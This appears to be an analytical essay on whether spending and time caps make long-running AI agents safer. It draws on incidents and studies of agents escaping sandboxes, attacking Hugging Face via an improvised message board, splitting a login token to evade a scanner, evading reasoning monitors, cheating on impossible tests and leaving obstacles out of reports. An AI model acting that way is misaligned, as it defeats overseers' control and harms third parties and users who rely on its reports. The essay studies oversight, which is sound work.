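In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used agents to rewrite Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, in a different programming language, Rust. Anthropic owns Bun, and he used a Claude model that the company hadn't yet released. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner reports that the job took 11 days and about 50 workflows, which are programs that hand out tasks to agents and collect the results. Up to 64 agents worked at once. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and he thinks three engineers would have needed about a year.

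Each agent's task was small. For each file, one agent translated it, two more looked for mistakes, and a fourth made corrections. For 1,448 files, that comes to nearly 5,800 tasks before anyone tried to compile the result. The $165,000 total averages about $24 for each of the 6,778 changes the agents saved, so even a fairly low cap on each run might have stopped few runs. With a $5 cap, the agents could still have spent the same amount over 33,000 runs.

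Sumner supervised the work mostly by correcting the workflows. He spent three hours settling the translation rules with Claude, reviewed Claude's write-up of them, and tried them on three files before starting on the rest. When he told the agents to get everything to compile, some replaced broken functions with empty ones. He had the reviewing agents reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours.

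He couldn't catch everything in time. About two minutes into the first full pass, agents sharing a folder began running commands that could hide or discard one another's unsaved work. Later, some of Bun's tests used so much memory and processor time that instructions weren't enough, and he had the operating system limit both. The disk still filled up, and the machine crashed several times. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the main translation as about two days of letting the agents run and waiting.

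### The odds over many runs

Let F be the probability that a run takes an out-of-scope action, meaning one with an effect outside what the operator approved. If N runs are independent, the probability that at least one of them takes such an action is

1 − (1 − F)^N

With F at 1%, the probability for 100 runs is 63%. An agent that wakes every hour makes 100 runs in just over four days. Tom's Guide's *I built a Claude agent to manage my inbox* suggests checking email every five minutes for a demanding boss, which takes the agent to 100 runs in under nine hours. To keep the probability for 100 runs to 5%, F would have to be about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

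Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives this formula for agents working separately but warns against assuming independence, since agents may share a model, a task or an environment. Without independence, the probability can be anywhere from F to NF, capped at 1. For 100 runs at 1% each, the range is 1% to 100%.

At the low end, either all hundred runs in a chain go wrong or none do, perhaps because they share a flaw in their stored instructions. At the high end, exactly one run in every chain goes wrong. Both cases average one bad run per chain, but shared flaws concentrate the bad runs in fewer chains.

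F can also change during a chain of runs. Suppose the note left by the 50th run omits one of the operator's restrictions, and F rises from 1% to 5% for the remaining 50 runs. If the runs are otherwise independent, the probability for the whole chain rises from 63% to 95%.

Capping each run still lets the total risk and the total bill grow with the number of runs. But a chain of short runs isn't necessarily more dangerous than one long run. If an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work, regardless of the run's length, a hundred one-hour runs carry the same risk as one hundred-hour run.

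### What passes from one run to the next

Drexler's side can fairly reply that bounded runs, joined by plans that people choose, can be safer than one long run because someone can inspect the work between runs. Suppose a run makes a mistake that later runs build on, and each inspection has an even chance of catching it. Catching it then takes two inspections on average. With a single long run, nobody might inspect the work until the end.

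An inspector first needs to see what the agent carries over from one run to the next. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) separates the stored session from the model's context window, and AI Central's *The Agentic Runtime* explains that the session holds a log of every event, which an inspector can read. But the Bun agents produced 690 million tokens of output. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person reading day and night would need about four years to read it all.

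People therefore rely on summaries, which can leave out something important. In the Missing Boundary study, one of 102 evaluations that Bouke audits, agents took out-of-scope actions in 87% of runs when a shortened record omitted the operator's restrictions. In another part of the study, restoring missing restrictions cut the rate from 62% to zero. The researchers had given the agents an opportunity to overstep, so these figures don't apply to ordinary work. But a note for the next run is also a shortened record, and the next agent may not know about a restriction that the note omits.

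Credentials often carry over unchanged from one run to the next. According to AI Central, Anthropic keeps its hosted agents' login tokens for some outside services in a vault that code the agent writes can't read. This makes the tokens harder to steal, but each new run can still use them. An agent with permission to delete customer records has that permission in each new run, however small its budget.

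Unfinished goals also carry over from one run to the next. The parts-ordering agent's goal stays in storage until the parts arrive, so ending a run after ten minutes doesn't end the goal.

Agents may also connect runs in ways nobody planned. Bouke counts seven incidents involving several agents, and in all of them the agents shared information through improvised channels, such as a dormant public wiki or a code-hosting site. An inspector who reads only the official notes would miss those messages.

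Even at the planned joins between runs, usually no person checks the work. The Bun port had thousands of joins, and at most of them the only inspector was another copy of Claude, which can catch mistakes but may share the first copy's blind spots. A person who checks between runs is also too late to prevent an action taken during one. Drexler's reply is therefore convincing for mistakes that build up slowly in a chain short enough for someone to follow, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database.

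### One budget for the whole chain

An owner can give the whole chain a single budget that every run must draw on. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) work out the rules for an agent that delegates to others. They begin with a news story about two agents that spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill.

Their contracts set out an agent's inputs, required output, permitted tools, resources and time limit, as well as what counts as success and what ends the work. If a group of agents has a budget B and the agents spend c₁, c₂ and so on, the rule is

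c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

A coordinating agent holds back perhaps 10% to 15% of the budget and divides the rest among the other agents, and whatever an agent doesn't use returns to the pool. An agent that takes on helpers must fund them from its own share, so adding layers of helpers can't raise the total. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that this holds however often agents retry, because retries use the same pool.

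In one of Ye and Tan's experiments, a pair of agents wrote and tested solutions to 70 programming problems. Under a contract, the pair had 50,000 tokens and three rounds per problem, with repeated updates on how much they had left. Without one, they had six rounds and no token limit. The contract cut average use by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60% (42 problems) to 52.9% (37 problems). That difference isn't statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

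The agents used only 7% of their token allowance on average, so most of the saving probably came from the reminders and the limit on rounds. At $10 per million tokens, the contract saves 31 cents a problem. If agents really do solve five fewer problems under the contract, that saving makes up for the loss only if each solution is worth less than about $4.40.

In another experiment, three agents researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics on a shared budget. Ye and Tan report no violations of their rule that the agents' shares must not add up to more than the total. One agent still used 56,000 tokens when its allowance was 40,000. As with Docker's tool, a call already in progress can overshoot the limit.

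These experiments tested agents working together on a single job, not an agent that sleeps and wakes, and Ye and Tan leave continuous operation to future work. Dividing a budget over months would also be harder, because agents predict their needs badly. Stronger agents predict them only somewhat better, as Lin and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.35 between an agent's ability and its awareness of its budget. With a common pool, nobody has to guess each run's share in advance.

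Shared budgets are easy to program incorrectly. Two agents might each see $10 left and each spend $8. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, from 21 open-source projects, and tested this error among others. Agents overspent in all 30 trials with a carelessly programmed shared counter, but never with one that handled requests one at a time. An early version of another tool, *Concordat* (2026), accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by giving a helper a negative amount.

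To prevent overspending, the software can set money aside before each call. Khan's default method sets aside four to six times what calls actually cost. If 16 agents each make a ten-cent call and the software reserves 50 cents for each, it ties up $8 to cover $1.60 of spending. A more exact estimate adds a second or two to each call. Khan's tool also works only within one running program, so a chain that lasts for weeks has to save its spending total between runs, in storage that the agent can't edit.

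An always-on agent has no last run, so its owner has to choose between a fixed total that will eventually stop it and a budget that renews automatically. With a renewing budget of $300 a month, the agent could spend $10,800 over three years. Many buyers would accept that, since Uber and Copilot's customers already have monthly limits. They would be less happy if an agent watching their servers used up its budget by the 20th and stopped until the next month.

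Money also remains a poor measure of harm. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes budgets that also limit how many irreversible actions an agent may take, with ceilings that can only fall as work passes from one agent to another. In tests, the full system of checks reduced the share of useful work completed by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another, a loss large enough to help a rival that runs without the checks. The ceilings apply to a single session, as Anthropic's dollar cap does, so an always-on agent could get a new allowance each time it wakes unless the count carried over.

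### State that expires

Ye and Tan's contracts also have a time limit. An owner could put similar end dates on an always-on agent's notes, timers and credentials. Expiring notes would disrupt the work most, because each later run would have to relearn the project. If the parts-ordering agent's records expired after a week, it could have no record of an order still on its way and order the same parts again, whereas records kept for thirty days would last until the delivery.

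Letting timers and credentials expire is less burdensome. The agent keeps its notes but can't start a new run or log in until its owner renews its access. Few buyers would switch sellers to avoid one click a month, though they might click without much thought. An agent that runs hourly can still make 720 runs in 30 days, so a monthly expiry mainly stops agents that their owners have forgotten.

### A person at chosen joins

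Approval adds the least delay when the work has to wait anyway. The manager's two days add less than a tenth to an order that takes more than three weeks. But spending 15 minutes reviewing each of Bun's 1,448 files would have taken Sumner 362 hours, more than the 264 hours in 11 days. He checked the translation rules, the three-file trial and the finished program instead. An error in the rules would have spread to every file, so a few hours spent checking them were more useful than the same time spent on individual files.

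An owner can also require approval for particular actions instead of for every run. In the setup Tom's Guide describes, Claude drafts replies to email, but Gmail users must review and send each one themselves. An agent that wakes every five minutes makes 288 runs a day, yet the user has to look only when it has written something. (The same agent adds invitations to the user's calendar without asking.)

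Letting an agent pass an impossible task to a person can also reduce cheating. ImpossibleBench, which Bouke also audits, gives agents programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. When GPT-5 could flag a task for a person, its cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%. In real use, someone would have to respond to those flags.

A company under pressure could automate the approval. *Concordat* has steps that only a "human" approver can decide, but the application's developer supplies that approver as a function and could write one that always approves.

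Buyers have good reason to keep approvals when a mistake would hurt them, such as when an agent agrees to a purchase price or sends a letter in their name. In other cases, they are paying for an agent that works unattended. If the developer's agent needs her permission to change shared code at 2 am, the test stays broken until she wakes up, while a rival's agent that doesn't need permission could have fixed it by 2:10.

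## Whether shorter runs are safer

Suppose one of the developer's tests can't pass because the new library has a bug. Her agent gets every other test working in an hour. After that, it might try harmless fixes until morning, leave her a note about the bug, or delete the test so that everything appears to pass. A one-hour budget gives it less time to resort to deleting the test.

An agent that does less has fewer chances to do harm, but it also finishes fewer jobs. If a budget halved both the harm and the number of jobs finished, the developer could get the same protection by giving the agent half as many jobs. A tight budget is better than that only if the part of a run it cuts off would do more harm, relative to the work completed, than the part it keeps. The best evidence that this happens comes from a test at OpenAI that went wrong in July 2026.

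### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. OpenAI turned off some of the safeguards in the versions its customers use, and ran the agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. Some agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also swapped messages on an improvised board that OpenAI hadn't approved.

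In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI links this behaviour to how long the agents worked. They rarely gave up on a task, and the longer OpenAI let a model work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the message board. Bouke estimates from OpenAI's chart that participation was about zero at the three lowest of seven reasoning-effort settings and about 7% at the highest. Some agents had far more reasoning tokens than OpenAI's products allow.

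The choice of task also mattered. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that agents were 47 times as likely to discuss one of these tasks as one of the other 700.

An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, since agents solved some of AISI's hacking tasks only when they had very large budgets. But a separate inquiry, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), also traced the trouble to impossible tasks. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for it. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had a task that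 was impossible because the weakness they had to use couldn't be exploited.

OpenAI says the agents went to Hugging Face for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test and didn't need any long-term ambition to do what they did. This is a problem for Drexler's claim that an assignment with an end gives an agent no reason to seek power. Every task had an end, but many agents couldn't reach it by permitted means, and some of them looked for more access.

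METR's work doesn't confirm the effect of run length. It covers only agents that joined the board, so there is no comparison group of agents that didn't join. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, and it didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report.

OpenAI's chart isn't a direct test of budgets either. A higher effort setting may change which ideas a model has as well as how long it works, whereas a cap ends a run early without changing what came before. Also, the research model behind most of the attack had sometimes earned rewards in training for going outside its intended environment, and it probed its surroundings more often as one of its training runs went on. A model without that history might use a long run differently.

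A 24-hour cap on each run might not have prevented the attack. According to METR's timeline, the main board's first message appeared on the evening of 8 July, more than 50 agents found it within a few hours, and the attack began on 11 July. The cap would have stopped the earliest arrivals before then. But OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of them also joined the board, where earlier agents could leave messages for later ones. The attack wound down after many runs ended on 12 July, which suggests that stopping agents works if enough of them stop together.

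### How the risk builds up

Bouke gives a simple model of what a cap achieves. A run consists of attempts, such as steps or submissions. At each attempt the agent has a probability s of finishing the job, g of stopping safely (by giving up or asking a person), and e of acting out of scope. Otherwise it tries again. Write h for s + g + e. The probability that the run is still going after t − 1 attempts is then (1 − h)^(t − 1), and the agent goes out of scope on the next attempt with probability e times that. Adding up the first K attempts gives the risk under a cap of K:

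(e/h)[1 − (1 − h)^K]

With the invented values e = 0.0005, s = 0.02 and g = 0.005, the risk is 1.0% under a cap of 27 attempts and 1.95% under a cap of 200. The looser cap allows more than seven times as many attempts but doesn't quite double the risk, because most runs end well before the 200th. If the agent can't finish the task, s is zero and runs last longer, so the risk is 1.3% under a cap of 27 and 6.1% under a cap of 200.

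Bouke also turns the formula round, to find the largest cap that keeps the risk within some tolerance ε:

K = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

With these values and a tolerance of 1%, the cap is 27 attempts if the agent can finish the task and 21 if it can't. An owner who tolerated 2% would need no cap on tasks the agent can finish, because the risk on those tasks never exceeds e/h, or 1.96%.

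The tighter cap also halves the share of possible tasks that an agent finishes, from 78% in 200 attempts to 39% in 27. The risk on these tasks halves too, because the ratio of out-of-scope runs to finished jobs is always e to s, which is one to 40 under either cap. As long as the chances stay constant, a cap makes possible tasks no safer per finished job, and all of the improvement comes from impossible tasks.

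An owner usually can't tell beforehand whether a job is possible. The table applies the same values to 1,000 jobs, 780 possible and 220 impossible, which is roughly the split between solved and unsolved tasks in OpenAI's test.

| Cap (attempts) | Jobs finished | Out-of-scope runs on possible jobs | Out-of-scope runs on impossible jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 307 | 7.7 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 566 | 14.1 | 8.5 |
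| 200 | 608 | 15.2 | 13.4 |

Lowering the cap from 200 to 100 loses 43 finished jobs and avoids about six out-of-scope runs, five of them on impossible jobs. If each finished job earns $200, as in the earlier example, each out-of-scope run avoided costs about $1,400 in lost revenue, before counting any saving on tokens. Lowering the cap further to 27 costs about $4,200 for each one avoided. Most of the out-of-scope runs that a moderate cap prevents are on jobs that could never succeed, while a very tight cap mainly stops jobs that would have finished.

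These calculations assume that the chances are the same at every attempt, which may not be true. An agent that has tried the honest fixes may turn to dishonest ones. If e rises from 0.0005 to 0.002 after the 50th attempt on an impossible task, the risk over 200 attempts goes from 6.1% to about 16%, while a cap of 50 would hold it to 2.2%. If instead the agent is most likely to overstep at the start, before it has learned how the system works, a cap reduces the risk by less than the formula predicts. To find out which is right, someone would need to record what agents did at each attempt. None of the 102 safety evaluations Bouke audited reports everything needed for the full model.

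Bouke splits e into a, the chance that the agent tries something out of scope, and b, the chance that the attempt succeeds. The owner can also make runs safer by lowering b, with stricter permissions or a better sandbox. In the example, halving b cuts the number of out-of-scope runs by about half without reducing the number of finished jobs.

### What the known incidents have in common

Real incidents give some support to the emphasis on impossible tasks. Bouke collected 22, from January 2025 to September 2026. In six, the agent couldn't complete its task within its permitted scope, and in nine more it's unclear from the reports whether it could. One of the six involved an Anthropic test whose target expired after 24 hours. A task can therefore become impossible while an agent is working on it, and this is more likely the longer the agent runs.

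According to 13 of the 22 reports, the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help. A few agents stopped or tried to. Google's Gemini broke off all three of its intrusions when it recognised that the targets were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but a faulty setting made the command fail; a budget would at least have ended that run.

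We can't tell from these counts how much more dangerous a long run is, because nobody knows how many long runs passed without incident. The counts also depend on judgment, and two readers of the same reports agreed on whether the task was possible in only 55% of cases. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the environment allowed the agent's action to take effect, usually through an internet connection that should have been closed. Closing it would have helped regardless of the length of the run.

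### When more effort makes no difference

*Test-time reasoning effort and unauthorized tool use in language-model agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports an experiment that seems to contradict OpenAI's data. Two versions of GPT-5.6 were given clerical work such as coding invoices and sorting bug reports. The goal was 100% completion, but honest work could reach only 80% to 90% because one or two items in each batch were stuck. In two of the three variants of each task, the models could have completed the remaining items with a tool that policy forbade. Neither version used it in any of the 840 runs, half at low reasoning effort and half at maximum.

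That doesn't prove the risk is zero, since the true rate for any one combination of variant and effort could be as high as 3.5% for one version of the model and 5.2% for the other. But the difference from the 7% on OpenAI's chart is hard to explain by chance.

Bouke says no violation could have shown up because the forbidden tool was blocked, but the tool worked in two of the variants, and Xu and Wu would have counted a call in the third as well. A better explanation is that the agents could succeed honestly. Policy told them to send stuck items to a separate channel, and an agent that did so had completed its task properly even without meeting the target. In OpenAI's test, an agent with an impossible task had no such way to succeed.

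The policy was also explicit, and no run could last more than 20 rounds of tool use, or 32 for a few tasks. At maximum effort, the model thought harder within a short run and used some of that effort to look up the rules more often, even when this gained it nothing. The experiment therefore covers short office jobs with clear rules, not an agent stuck on one problem for days. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two versions tested, also took part in the Hugging Face incident, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation.

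A zero in both conditions can't reveal a small effect. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, used tasks on which agents overstep much more often. All 286 tasks could be finished within what the user had allowed. Over 6,864 runs with four models, agents went beyond their authority in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Some of these breaches were trivial, such as adding a reaction to the user's own pull request (a proposed change to code). More effort also made some models better behaved and others worse. Still, the averages fit the idea that extra work adds little danger when an agent can finish its job. They also show that agents sometimes overstep even when they could finish the job without doing so.

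On coding tasks, more effort seems to lead to more shortcuts. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the official fix on 15.9% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks at low effort and 75.0% at very high effort. The benchmark draws on real software whose fixes already exist. A good programmer might also read old fixes, and doing so is harmless, but it makes the benchmark a poor guide to new problems, where there is no fix to find. A tight budget may appear to reduce capability partly because it gives the agent less time to find the existing fix.

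### Agents that are told to keep going

Long runs usually come with instructions to keep working, and those instructions, rather than the length, could be causing the trouble. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *Unfinished-Bench*. They built 97 office scenarios in which an agent can't finish its job without breaking a rule, for example by making a payment that still lacks a second signature. In half the runs, the agent could stop when it liked. In the other half, the agent was told to finish the job, and whenever it stopped early the software sent it back to work, up to six times.

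With the rule in an internal document, this persistence raised the share of runs that broke it from 32.2% to 43.6%, averaged over 12 models with openly available weights. The typical run grew from 22 tool calls to 41. Shortening runs by removing the restarts would have prevented at most half of the added violations, because in half the cases where an agent broke the rule only under persistence, it did so before the software had first sent it back.

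Lee and colleagues also had the software wake the agent with a neutral notice that didn't tell it to continue. In 23 of 24 comparisons, violations didn't rise significantly. The instruction to continue seems to have done more harm than the opportunity to keep working. This matters for the coding tools described earlier, whose built-in commands keep an agent working on a goal until it is complete. An owner could keep the long run but soften the instruction.

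The owner could also state the rule in her own instructions, where the agent pays most attention to it. Persistent agents broke a rule in 8.5% of runs when the user's instructions stated it, a fifth as often as when it was in a document. Nearly all the agents that broke the document's rule had already opened the page it was on, so not having seen the rule doesn't explain the difference. Restating a rule takes little effort, provided the owner knows which rules will apply to the job.

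The choice of model made more difference than either of these conditions. Without persistence, six of the 12 models broke the documents' rules in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six did so in no more than 6.2%. Lee and colleagues did not test closed models such as Claude or GPT-6, or any models trained specifically for very long runs.

### Harm in the first few minutes

Some of the worst accidents can happen in a short run. In July 2025 an agent deleted a production database, which holds the live data a business depends on. The deletion is the only one of the 22 incidents in Bouke's collection that happened during ordinary use, and Bouke attributes it to the agent's permissions. No practical cap on time or money rules out a single cheap command like that.

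Zhang and colleagues open with a more everyday example. A user asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete, and while drawing up the list it archives and deletes some of them. The agent exceeds its authority during a short, easy job, so a budget small enough to stop it would be too small for the job itself.

A budget can itself cause damage if it stops the agent at a bad moment. An agent moving customer records might delete each batch before writing it to the new system. If the budget runs out between the two steps, the batch is lost. A system that checks its limits only between steps, as Docker's does, avoids interrupting a single command, but it can still stop the agent between two commands that belong together.

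An agent that knows its limit is close might also take risks it would otherwise avoid. It loses little by making another honest attempt when it has plenty left, but on the last one a shortcut may be the only way to finish. The evidence so far is indirect. In the programming tests in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), agents that could submit several times cheated more than agents with one submission, probably because failing made them more likely to try something else. That shows the effect of repeated failure, not of an approaching limit. Bouke audited 102 evaluations and found only five that clearly disclose the whole budget to the agent, and 90 that don't specify whether the agent knows it. Bouke proposes running the same tasks both with and without telling the agent its budget, which would measure the effect directly.

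Telling an agent about its budget may not help much either. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents rarely stop searching even when they judge further searching useless, and that a reminder of the budget barely changes this. An owner could hide the limit, as Xu and Wu did, so that the agent has no deadline to react to. But then the agent couldn't pace itself or make sure its work is usable when it runs out of budget.

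### Letting the agent give up

If much of the danger comes from agents stuck on impossible jobs, the owner can give them an acceptable way to stop. Zhong and colleagues tried this with agents that, much like the developer's, could pass their tests only by cheating, for example by changing the tests or writing code that detected them.

Letting the models flag a task for a person, which ended the run, cut cheating on one set of impossible tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. Performance on the original, possible tasks dropped only slightly.

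The same experiments give a rough idea of what a budget would have achieved. Going from one submission to as many as ten raised the average cheating rate on that set from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the unaltered tasks from 80% to 83%. Cutting submissions back to one would therefore reduce cheating by five percentage points and lose three points of honest work. For GPT-5, the option to flag reduced cheating by 45 points. (The five-point figure is an average over all the models tested, so the two aren't strictly comparable.)

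Bouke's model shows why an exit can be so effective. In the example of 1,000 jobs with a cap of 200 attempts, if the agent's chance of stopping safely at each attempt on impossible tasks rises from 0.5% to 5%, out-of-scope runs on those tasks fall from 13.4 to 2.2. That is slightly fewer than with the 27-attempt cap, and the agents still finish 608 jobs. But the agent has to recognise which tasks are impossible. If it gives up just as readily on the others, it finishes only 221 of the 780 possible jobs, and its operator will lose customers to a competitor whose agents keep trying.

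Claude Opus 4.1 cheated about as often as GPT-5 on the same tasks, and the option to flag reduced its cheating much less. These models are also from 2025, and cheating on a programming test does far less harm than breaking into a company. But some evidence from other kinds of work suggests that contact with a person helps. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents that consulted the user before finishing went beyond their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The agents chose whether to ask, so part of the difference may be that more careful agents ask more questions.

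Better instructions can also make agents safer without shortening their runs. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated on 92% of a simpler set of impossible tasks under their loosest instructions, but on only 1% when it was told to stop and explain any faulty tests. The benefit was much smaller on the harder set, where looser instructions raised the rate from 54% to 66%. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI repeated part of its hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to break into systems they should have left alone fell by a factor of up to a hundred or more.

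These alternatives weaken the case for a tight budget because they prevent harm that the budget would otherwise have prevented. In the example, once agents reliably give up on impossible jobs, lowering the cap from 200 attempts to 100 still loses 43 finished jobs but avoids only about one out-of-scope run instead of six. The cost of avoiding each out-of-scope run rises from about $1,400 to $7,900. An owner who trusts her agents to give up therefore has good reason to loosen the cap, even if she cares about safety, but only if her trust is justified. The agents that attacked Hugging Face almost never gave up, and a budget stops an agent whether or not it would have given up on its own.

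## What could hold budgets in place

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong during limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model was looking for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps and had been told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The public project it was working on asks for results on GitHub, and the model followed the project's instructions instead. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step. In another case, a scanner blocked a login token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running.

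OpenAI stopped internal use of the model and later restored limited access with four changes. It turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions through long runs, which OpenAI's models had been poor at. It added a monitor that reads the whole course of a run and can pause it, after which the user decides whether to continue. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing. The changes did not include a shorter limit on runs, and neither did OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in which the company promises stronger isolation, less internet access and more monitoring.

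People who expect budgets to lose can argue that OpenAI left out a tight cap because it wanted the model for long runs, which a cap would have prevented. OpenAI also kept adjusting the new safeguards to interrupt users less. Another possible reason is that the other safeguards made a cap unnecessary. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since it restored access.

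That evidence is weak, because the model didn't necessarily attempt the same thing on replay and OpenAI graded the results itself. One of the misses OpenAI counted as minor was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command did nothing only because it timed out. OpenAI doesn't mention comparing its safeguards with a cap, so the episode is compatible with both explanations. A half-hour cap would have ended the GitHub run before the model found the hole, although a second run could have continued the search from the first one's notes.

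A seller under pressure from rivals will find a monitor much easier to keep than a cap, because a monitor interrupts fewer good runs. Suppose ten of 1,000 long runs are going wrong. A cap that stops 300 runs interrupts at least 290 good ones. A monitor that catches eight of the ten, with false alarms on 2% of the rest, interrupts about 20 good runs, and each can resume once the user has checked it.

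Unlike monitoring, a cap can limit an agent whose misbehaviour goes undetected. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. A token meter outside the model should still count the tokens used for hidden actions, so a cap is most useful when monitoring fails.

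### Pauses and permanent limits

The recent record on promises that could slow a company down is mixed. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race would predict that a precaution depends on being well ahead.

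Yet both companies later stopped valuable work. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Straits Times reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had tightened security and assigned teams of agents to look for ways out.

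OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and had expected to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for business customers at the time, so a company in close competition can hold back a more autonomous agent because the agent oversteps.

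OpenAI held back for less than two months, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to the system card, as thezvi quotes it, the new model matches GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often leaves out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had named a similar fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, though the card's comparison is with GPT-6 Astra.

A pause costs a company money only while it lasts, but a permanent cap keeps costing money. Suppose agents bring a company $10 million a day. Stopping them for two weeks costs $140 million. A cap that loses 5% of sales costs $500,000 a day, so after 280 days it has cost as much as the pause. A company can also justify a pause to its investors and staff by pointing to a recent incident, but it has to keep justifying a cap through long stretches when nothing goes wrong. So although the pauses of 2026 are good evidence that companies will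 accept a large temporary loss, they are weak evidence that companies would accept a smaller permanent one.

The September pause did leave one restriction in place. OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and testing its strongest models, which presumably make some of that training less realistic. But the restriction applies to research models, so customers can't compare them with a rival's product. It also limits what an agent can access, not how long it runs.

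### Renewal by a person

OpenAI's monitor leaves the user to decide whether a run should continue, and a budget that only a person can renew requires the same decision at a fixed point. Both safeguards work only if the person actually considers whether to continue, but experienced Claude Code users already let the agent act without approval in more than 40% of sessions.

Approval tends to become routine when refusals are rare. Suppose an owner gets 20 renewal requests a week, each takes 15 minutes to check properly, and one in 200 deserves a refusal. On average, she spends 50 hours over ten weeks to find one request she should refuse. If she starts approving them unread, she saves five hours a week and will probably notice no difference for months. Reading the agents' reports may not help much either, when agents underestimate how much more they need and leave out known obstacles. Test results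 or a list of changed files would give her firmer evidence.

People do pay attention when they have to live with the result. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reviews a study of 6,000 real coding sessions in which users corrected, interrupted or otherwise pushed back on the agent in 44% of turns, and kept only 44% of its code. However, they were mostly judging whether the code was good rather than whether the agent had exceeded its permission.

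Limited human attention could even give a firm a commercial reason to cap its agents. Bhati cites research on more than 100,000 developers, which found that autonomous agents raised the number of code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. If a firm's releases are waiting for reviewers, longer runs mostly lengthen the queue. Bhati proposes choosing the plan for each job that makes the following score as high as possible:

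V − λC − μL − νH

V is the expected value of work that passes all its checks, C is the cost, L is the expected loss from failures, and H is the human attention the plan needs. The Greek letters are weights the organisation chooses. Drexler's score had no term for attention. With H in the score, a firm short of reviewers would prefer smaller or fewer jobs, even if tokens cost nothing.

This support weakens as firms automate review. If software takes over most checking, H falls and the same formula favours longer runs. Bhati accepts some automated review, because if a person had to read every line, agents could produce only as much as people can read. He suggests strict review for risky changes and lighter review for the rest. Under that scheme, a person would still decide whether to renew the budget of an agent working on a payment system, while software would renew the budget of one correcting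 a manual. But Bhati also asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it.

### Insurance, audits and oversight rules

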